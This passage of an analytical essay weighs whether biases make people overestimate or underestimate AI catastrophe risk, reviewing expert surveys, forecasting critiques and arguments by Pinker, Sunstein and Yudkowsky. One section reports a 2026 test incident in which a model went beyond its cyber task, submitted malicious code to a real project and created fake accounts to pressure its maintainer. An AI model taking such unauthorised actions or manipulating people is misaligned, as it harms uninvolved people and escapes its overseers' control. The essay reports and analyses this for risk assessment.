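| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimate for 2100 is five times higher if AI progress is rapid. An expert who changed her mind about the speed of progress could therefore change her estimate a great deal without becoming more or less fearful.

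The survey's respondents also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put it at 62 per cent and the median superforecaster at 70 per cent, but the public put it at only 35 per cent. If people in general exaggerated the dangers of AI, one would expect the public's estimate to be the highest.

A different panel gave much higher estimates. The specialists who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also estimated how likely each of the 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or comparable harm to things such as democracy or privacy. They gave 18 of the risks a chance of more than 10 per cent, and the highest was 21.5 per cent, for AI with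 dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with those of the institute's panel. Its median expert gave a one in four chance that the smaller disaster, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62 per cent chance of the disaster happening gives a roughly 15 per cent chance, by 2031, of any AI disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The other panel gave 21.5 per cent to a single kind of AI risk killing a million people, costing $100 billion or doing comparable harm to society. That survey's broad definition of harm may explain part of the difference.

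The way the survey asked for probabilities may also explain part of its high estimates. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that displays the results online, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who had no idea would naturally give each level 20 points, which implies a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The researchers then averaged the answers, which lets a minority raise the result. If four experts in five gave catastrophe 2 per cent and the fifth divided the points evenly, the average would be 5.6 per cent. The estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 5 per cent for all 24 risks, even when the experts assumed that people took sensible precautions.

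The researchers describe the figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. They add that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk above or below the 10 per cent threshold. Their ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, because every risk went through the same procedure.

It is unclear who should make these probability estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes it as an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate, for example, how much an AI system would help with one step of a cyberattack. Participants also discussed using language models to simulate experts. Some simulated experts' estimates have closely followed those of human experts, but a faithful simulation would also reproduce human mistakes.

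### Probabilities without a track record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they compare ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can use physics and observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a huge one should occur. But there are no past cases of AI destroying humanity and no theory from which to calculate its probability, and they call estimates made without either "feelings dressed up as numbers".

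The tournament's results partly support them. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction through AI at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at most a hundredth of that. Most of these people can't be close to the truth, but the spread doesn't show whether the typical estimate is too high or too low.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that this bias wouldn't show up in forecasters' track records. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Her errors are so rare and so small that, by their calculation, it would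 take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that a perfect forecaster was better.

That number depends on the choice of test. The two forecasters predict different events, and only 1 per cent of the events are rare enough for the difference to matter. If researchers tested her only on very rare events, they would catch her much sooner. Suppose she gave a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million. She would expect three of them to happen, and almost certainly none would. If her figures were right, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of none happening. Researchers could in principle detect gross exaggeration of rare events this way, though they would need millions of cases to distinguish one in a million from one in ten million. Even then, a person's record on other rare events might not show how accurate her forecasts about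 AI are.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the scoring in forecasting competitions encourages forecasters who are unsure to report the higher end of their range. Under a common rule, someone who gives an event zero probability can never recover if it happens. But the higher end may be close to the right answer. If Ines thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, her overall probability is the average, 0.505 per cent. The rules of probability require this answer, and the scoring rule rewards her for reporting it honestly, even though she seems to have leaned towards the more frightening number.

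The case against using probability estimates in policy is stronger than the case that the estimates are inflated. A government that restricts the release of AI models burdens people who may fairly ask why, and "the median forecaster said 3 per cent" is a poor answer if the forecasters can't explain the figure. But the government still has to decide what to do about AI, and rejecting the estimates doesn't help it decide how much precaution is enough.

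### One per cent by default

Some writers reply that the exact number hardly matters because so much is at stake. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has argued that if there is even a 1 per cent chance that the stakes are extremely high, then they are high in expectation. A 1 per cent chance of eight billion deaths is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", which is giving an implausible claim a probability such as 1 per cent without much new evidence for it. His main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis, the hypothesis that the risk of extinction is very high now but will soon fall and stay extremely low for perhaps a million years or more. Some philosophers use it to argue that preventing extinction now is enormously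 valuable. Thorstad also thinks the claim that AI poses a significant risk in the near future needs better support.

Anyone can invent a claim with high stakes. Thorstad imagines a future in which a dictator named Carol tortures every living being for a very long time. Nobody gives this a 1 per cent chance, and at most 100 mutually exclusive stories could each have that probability, so most detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities. A claim with many parts is also less likely than any one of them. If the time of perils hypothesis has four parts, and each has a 10 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the hypothesis has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true.

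Chappell replied in the comments on Thorstad's post that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions extreme, such as great confidence about what technology can't do in the coming centuries. In his view, whoever wants to change the other's mind has to offer a reason, and Thorstad can't treat his starting point as the default and demand extensive arguments only from those who disagree. Chappell also thinks that refusing to estimate a probability amounts in practice to treating it as zero.

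Thorstad is right that the size of a possible loss isn't evidence that it will happen, and Chappell doesn't show that 1 per cent is the correct figure for anything in particular. But Thorstad's argument from competing stories works best against detailed stories. "An AI will kill everyone in 2041 with an engineered virus" is one of thousands of similar stories and should start with a tiny probability. "People will lose control of AI in some way that kills most of them" includes all of those stories and many others, so the right starting probability for it may be much higher, though counting stories can't show how much higher.

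### The chance of a flawed argument

A very low estimate needs support as well. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), the philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg considered physicists' assurances that a particle accelerator would not destroy the Earth. An argument that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance makes the disaster that unlikely only if the argument is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

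P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent. The possibility of a mistake then adds 1 in 100,000 to the overall probability, which is 10,000 times the original estimate. Lowering that estimate to one in a trillion would make almost no difference, since nearly all of the probability comes from the possibility of a mistake. Holdren made much the same point about reactor safety in the 1970s.

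This sets a minimum for low estimates, but that minimum depends on how likely the disaster would be if the argument failed. Thorstad could reply that 1 per cent is the sort of unsupported figure he objects to. If it were one in a million instead, the possibility of a mistake would add only one in a billion, doubling the original estimate.

High estimates are much less sensitive than very low ones to the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. If an argument gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe but has a 1 in 10 chance of being worthless, the probability falls only to about 18 per cent, even if catastrophe is almost impossible when the argument is worthless. This doesn't make the argument any better, and a sceptic may put the chance that it is worthless far above 1 in 10.

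The graduates' answer of 1 in 30 million for extinction through AI requires extraordinary confidence. If someone who gives that answer would raise it to 1 per cent on learning that her reasons were wrong, then to be consistent she must think there is less than a 1 in 300,000 chance that they are wrong.

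## Whether the biases carry over to AI risk

Someone who thinks that people exaggerate the danger of AI could use the research on dread to argue as follows:

1. An AI catastrophe is dreaded, unfamiliar and uncontrollable.
2. People worry more about hazards with these features than the evidence warrants.
3. So people worry more about an AI catastrophe than the evidence warrants.

If the claim about such hazards describes only a tendency, AI could be an exception. The evidence for both premises is patchy. The Italian workers in the 2025 survey found AI unfamiliar, but they didn't dread it unusually strongly or rate it as very risky. Rating studies can show which hazards worry people most, but not whether people worry too much.

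### What Pinker and Sunstein claim

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument about catastrophes in general, in a newspaper essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. Because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters, he regards any probability given for a rare one as an expression of someone's confidence. He thinks these estimates "tend to be inflated by the Availability and Negativity biases"; negativity bias is the tendency to pay more attention to bad news than good. He also thinks commentators have a motive to exaggerate, since they seem serious when they predict doom and naive when they stay calm. He counts annihilation by AI among the threats that strike him as "the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug", the fault that programmers feared would crash computers on January 1, 2000.

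Pinker's evidence about the Y2K bug goes beyond a single uneventful night. He writes that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no problems either. They may have depended less on old software, but they do provide a comparison with those that prepared. Still, their experience is evidence about date fields rather than AI, and Pinker says that it doesn't make every warning a false alarm.

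Pinker was harsher in a later statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He called discussions of AI as a threat to human existence "unmoored" from cognitive psychology, "real AI" and other subjects, and accused participants of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

Pinker concedes in the essay that people's emotions "are irrelevant if the risks are real", and he gives two reasons besides psychology to think that this one isn't. One is that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. The two go together in humans, but engineers could design an intelligent machine without any wish for power. The other is that a catastrophe would require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a brilliant AI that causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Neither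 argument depends on people being biased, and if both are wrong, evidence of bias can't show that the risk isn't real.

Sunstein treats AI as a case where the probability of catastrophe is unknown, rather than as a case of probability neglect. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), he asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and sees no basis for an answer. He concludes that strong protective measures can be reasonable when nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as an example.

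### Whether specialists share the public's biases

Most participants in the studies of dread were students or members of the public, while many of the people who warn about AI are specialists. Their training may not protect them, since Yudkowsky describes several studies in which professionals made common errors of judgment. In one, analysts at a forecasting congress estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Other analysts estimated the chance that this would happen *and* that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

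AI specialists may likewise be too easily convinced by a detailed story of catastrophe or by a detailed reassurance. A plan might keep people safe only if a company tests its model properly, an inspector understands the results and the government acts on them. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, the plan has only a 73 per cent chance.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, financial analysts judged unfamiliar stocks by a general feeling, expecting the ones they thought were good to have both high returns and low risk. With familiar stocks, they expected the riskier ones to pay more, as economic theory predicts. Their expertise seems to have helped mainly with the stocks they knew, and nobody has that kind of experience of an AI catastrophe. But judging by feeling would make an enthusiast underestimate the risk of AI. Yudkowsky recalls that he once expected greater benefits from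 AI than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it. He began to worry only after working through the problems in detail.

Specialists can also be overconfident in either direction. Doctors in one study estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with coughs. Among the patients they were most confident had it, their estimates averaged 88 per cent, but fewer than 20 per cent had the disease. The doctors may have exaggerated the danger because missing a case seemed worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, and AI safety researchers might do the same. The physicist Enrico Fermi made the opposite mistake when Leo Szilard suggested that a chain reaction could power a nuclear bomb. Fermi replied "Nuts!" because he thought the possibility too remote to investigate.

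A newer argument is about social pressure. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber in which giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. This could well inflate its members' estimates, but an engineer whose salary and reputation depend on AI has reasons to give a low one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might also underestimate the risk. They find the reasons for this less persuasive and set them aside, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers. That is a sensible rule for political debate, but it doesn't establish whether the estimates are too high overall.

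### Weighting a probability that nobody knows

In the experiments on decision weights, researchers told people the odds. Nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe, so people have to estimate the probability themselves before they can give it too much weight. The table applies the 1992 weighting formula for losses to four possible estimates of the chance that AI will kill all eight billion people.

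| Believed chance of extinction | Decision weight | Weight divided by chance | Expected deaths | Expected deaths if the weight replaces the chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 | 800 million | 1.4 billion |
| 3% (AI specialists' median in 2022) | 8.1% | 2.7 | 240 million | 650 million |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median in 2022) | 2.1% | 5.5 | 30 million | 170 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0072% | 72 | 8,000 | 580,000 |

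Suppose a safety programme is worth its cost only if the danger's expected death toll exceeds 100,000. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million would support the programme if she overweighted that chance, and oppose it once she corrected herself. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent would support it either way, as would the typical superforecaster. The bottom row depends on a formula that nobody has tested on such small probabilities, so the correction is least reliable in the case where it would change the decision.

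Correcting the weight a person gives to a probability doesn't correct her estimate of that probability. If the person who says 10 per cent ought to say one in a million, her estimate is 100,000 times too high, and we can't detect that error from a choice between gambles.

Tiny probability estimates may also need a correction in the opposite direction. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and how sure they were. When people put the odds that they were right at a million to one or higher, they were wrong 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert calls something a million-to-one chance without accident statistics or a precise, well-confirmed model, the odds are probably more like 20 to 1. Taken literally, this would raise a probability of one in a million almost 50,000-fold, while the correction for overweighting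 divides its influence by 72. Yudkowsky says the conversion isn't exact. It also can't apply to every remote disaster, because then even the dictator in Thorstad's example would get a probability of about 5 per cent.

If Sunstein is right that there is no basis for putting any number on the risk, people can't be said to overweight it, because there is no correct weight to exceed. This is also a problem for Pinker. He could still claim that bias raises people's estimates, but to claim that they are too high, he needs some idea of the right answer, which has to come from his arguments about intelligence and testing.

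Some writers defend taking precautions without estimating probabilities at all. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology for which governments should follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. Sunstein's main objections are that eliminating the worst outcomes of AI could mean giving up great gains in health and wealth, and that a society that spent money to eliminate every conceivable catastrophe might ruin itself. He thinks the rule makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's and avoiding it means giving up fairly little. Someone could therefore support precautions against AI without being frightened of it, but she would have to show that they don't require giving up too much.

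The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks that even well-qualified commentators on AI forget this. Showing that people exaggerate a risk is therefore not enough to dismiss it. If they exaggerate tenfold and believe in a 10 per cent chance, the true chance is still 1 per cent. Pinker reasons similarly in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he wrote that a 5 per cent chance of passing a tipping point into catastrophe would justify preventive action, just as people buy fire extinguishers. So he disagrees with people who fear AI mostly about how large the probability is.

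### Whether lack of control is a feeling or a fact

Someone who fears flying may prefer to drive herself, even though the pilot has the plane under control. Her fear reflects her own lack of control and can mislead her about the danger.

The worry about advanced AI is that *nobody* will be able to control it. A passenger who learned that the pilot had lost control of the plane would be right to be afraid. Whether similar fear is warranted for AI depends on what engineers can make their systems do, which can't be settled by research on nervous passengers. That research does suggest one possible mistake, which is counting the lack of control twice. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent because she doubts that engineers can control AI shouldn't raise the figure again because the idea of an uncontrollable machine unnerves her.

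Tests of AI models provide direct evidence about control. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) discovered that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. One was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, whose task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. No real-world harm resulted.

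The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was especially pronounced in this model, but models from other companies gave similar results.

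These findings are evidence about the hazard, whether a reader finds them horrifying or dull. A highly capable model attacked real people after wrongly concluding that they were simulated, though Pinker thought it absurd that a brilliant machine would do damage through elementary misunderstandings. The incident gives some support to his argument about testing, because testers did find the fault, but the test itself let the model reach uninvolved people.

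The findings don't show that a catastrophe is likely. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release, so 9 in 43 isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use. Bullying a software maintainer is also a long way from overpowering humanity. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal makes the related point that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply to current technology, not to the future systems that people worry about. The incident should make people less sure that developers can keep a capable model within its limits. How much it should raise their estimates of the chance of extinction depends on how closely they think such failures are connected to extinction.

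### The argument that people worry too little

Yudkowsky uses psychology to argue that people may be underreacting to AI. People tend to underreact to dangers that are unprecedented, too large to imagine and unpleasant to think about, and extinction is all three. The argument about dread reaches the opposite conclusion but has the same form, so his argument needs the same tests.

Yudkowsky has good evidence that people rely too much on experience. Researchers who studied flood plains found that residents treated the worst recent flood as the worst they needed to worry about. When governments built dams, floods became rarer and people took fewer precautions, so average yearly damage rose. Someone who has seen only minor AI failures might become complacent in the same way. But people have also seen many AI catastrophes in films. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films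 almost as if they were precedents, which could make an AI takeover seem more likely than it is. He also suggests that films may instead make people feel safe, because the world is usually saved in the end.

Yudkowsky also describes studies in which people hardly responded to the size of a problem. They would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds and $88 to save 200,000. In another study, a 600-fold increase in deaths from chlorinated drinking water raised the amount people would pay only fourfold. If people's concern grows much more slowly than the death toll, the death of everyone may trouble them little more than the loss of a city. However, these studies don't show whether $88 was too little for 200,000 birds or $80 was too much for 2,000.

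Insensitivity to size can also offset insensitivity to probability. Suppose Peter reacts the same way to every disaster, however many people it might kill and however unlikely it is, and that his level of concern is about right for a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths, an expected loss of 10 lives. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths has an expected loss of 1,000 lives, so his concern is a hundredth of what it should be. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss is one life, and his concern is ten times what it should be. We can't tell which mistake he is making without knowing the probability.

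Some other evidence for neglect concerns what people do rather than what they believe. When psychologists let smoke into a room, 75 per cent of people sitting alone reported it, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People who suspect that AI is dangerous may likewise wait for somebody else to react. But they would also wait if AI were harmless, so their hesitation isn't evidence that it is dangerous.

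These biases may affect specialists too. People often overestimate their control over events and tend to grow fonder of things they see frequently, which could make developers too trusting of a system they built and use every day. This is plausible, but like the argument from dread, it extrapolates from general findings about people. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that there was no experimental literature on how people think about existential risks.

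### Why a list of biases has no net direction

Pinker and Yudkowsky can use the same research against each other. People tend to overestimate the chance that a whole series of events will happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. If seven independent events each have a 90 per cent chance, the chance of all seven is only 48 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 52 per cent. Pinker thinks an AI catastrophe would require a long chain of doubtful assumptions to be true, in which case people will probably overestimate its chance. Yudkowsky thinks extinction could happen in many separate ways, in which case they will probably underestimate it. Deciding between them requires studying AI as well as psychology.

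Counting the biases that raise estimates of AI risk and those that lower them doesn't show the net effect, because biases differ in strength. If three biases each doubled an estimate, together multiplying it by eight, and a fourth cut it to a tenth, the result would still be slightly too low. To calculate the net effect, researchers would have to measure how strongly each bias affects the people concerned on this question and learn how the biases combine. They would also need to know what those people would believe without the biases.

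Even if a bias has been measured, the belief it influenced could still be true. A thermometer that reads one degree too high may show 40 degrees for a child whose temperature is 39, but the child still has a fever. If a man believes in an AI takeover only because he saw a film, he has no good reason for his belief and should give it up, but he shouldn't conclude that a takeover is impossible, because he has no evidence against it either.

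Yudkowsky advises finding an opponent's factual errors before diagnosing psychological ones. In his example, a critic may call a novel about an asteroid that destroys civilisation hysterical, but estimating the chance of an impact requires studying astronomy and the historical record. He also warns that people who know a lot about biases can become worse reasoners if they look for them only in arguments they dislike, a warning that applies equally to his own list and Pinker's.

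Bias matters when one person relies on another's judgement. A minister who can't assess the technical arguments may have to treat specialists' estimates as evidence, so she has good reason to ask whether they are paid to be optimistic or admired for being pessimistic. If she can check an argument herself, the biases of the person who made it matter much less.

### Who might overreact and who might neglect

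Some people may be prone to neglect AI risk and others to overreact to it, just as some homeowners would pay nothing for insurance and others would pay far too much. The choice experiments suggest that overreaction is most likely in people who have read that an AI catastrophe has a small probability, accept the figure and can picture the event vividly. Members of a group that admires high estimates may also gradually raise their own. Neglect seems more likely in people who use AI every day without trouble, and in developers who have grown used to their own systems.

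Public attention may have moved towards neglect for a time. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) notes that more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. It suggests that by March 2026 people had stopped talking about the end of the world and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. They may still have been worried, since polls from 2023 to 2025 showed steady concern about losing control of AI. Even if they were less worried, that wouldn't necessarily be neglect, because they might have learned something reassuring.

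Researchers could test for both mistakes by asking people how likely a catastrophe is and which precautions they support, then showing them new evidence and asking again. People might be neglecting probability if their estimate fell a hundredfold but they still wanted the same expensive precautions, or neglecting the danger if their estimate rose a hundredfold but they still saw no reason to act.

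### Pandemics and nuclear war

In early 2020, shortly before COVID-19 became a disaster that killed millions of people, writers used the argument from bias against fear of the disease. In a Bloomberg Opinion column, Sunstein wrote that many people were "more scared than they have any reason to be", and that probability neglect best explained their fear. The disease was new and could be fatal, which he thought was more than enough to trigger it. An earlier opinion piece in the Anchorage Daily News (2020) blamed such fears partly on the availability heuristic, since people could easily remember the alarms over Ebola and Zika.

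Sunstein was writing mainly about each reader's own chance of infection, which was still low in most of North America and Europe, and he said that nobody yet knew how large the threat was. But a low risk today is a poor guide to how an epidemic will develop. If infections double every three days, they multiply about a thousandfold in a month. People who cancelled trips may have been thinking about the risk next month, or about infecting others, rather than ignoring probability. *Does the COVID-19 pandemic refute probability neglect?* (2020) argues that Sunstein was not justified in applying the idea to the pandemic.

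Hindsight makes his column look worse than it was. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city should have guarded against a flood. Of those who didn't know the outcome, 24 per cent thought precautions had been necessary, compared with 57 per cent of those who knew a flood had followed. A similar column about Ebola in America in 2014 would look right today, because very few people there caught it. Both diseases were frightening and unfamiliar to most Americans, so readers couldn't have used those features to tell which alarm to take seriously. Information about how each disease spread was much more useful.

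People dread nuclear war at least as much as AI, and few of them have any control over it. Yet Pinker calls it a real threat that is nowhere near being solved. He distinguishes it from AI by the weapons and the history of dangerous confrontations, not by how people feel. He also points out that fear can be dangerous. In his account, the nuclear arms race of the 1960s began with fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. So even someone who rightly fears nuclear war can misjudge a particular nuclear threat.

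Pinker also takes comfort from the 85 per cent fall in nuclear stockpiles and from the fact that nuclear terrorism has never happened, despite forty years of expert predictions. If the chance of an attack had been 10 per cent a year, there would have been only about a 1.5 per cent chance of going forty years without one, compared with 67 per cent if the yearly chance had been 1 per cent. The lack of an attack is therefore strong evidence against anyone who put the yearly chance at 10 per cent or more, but hardly any evidence against someone who put it at 1 per cent.
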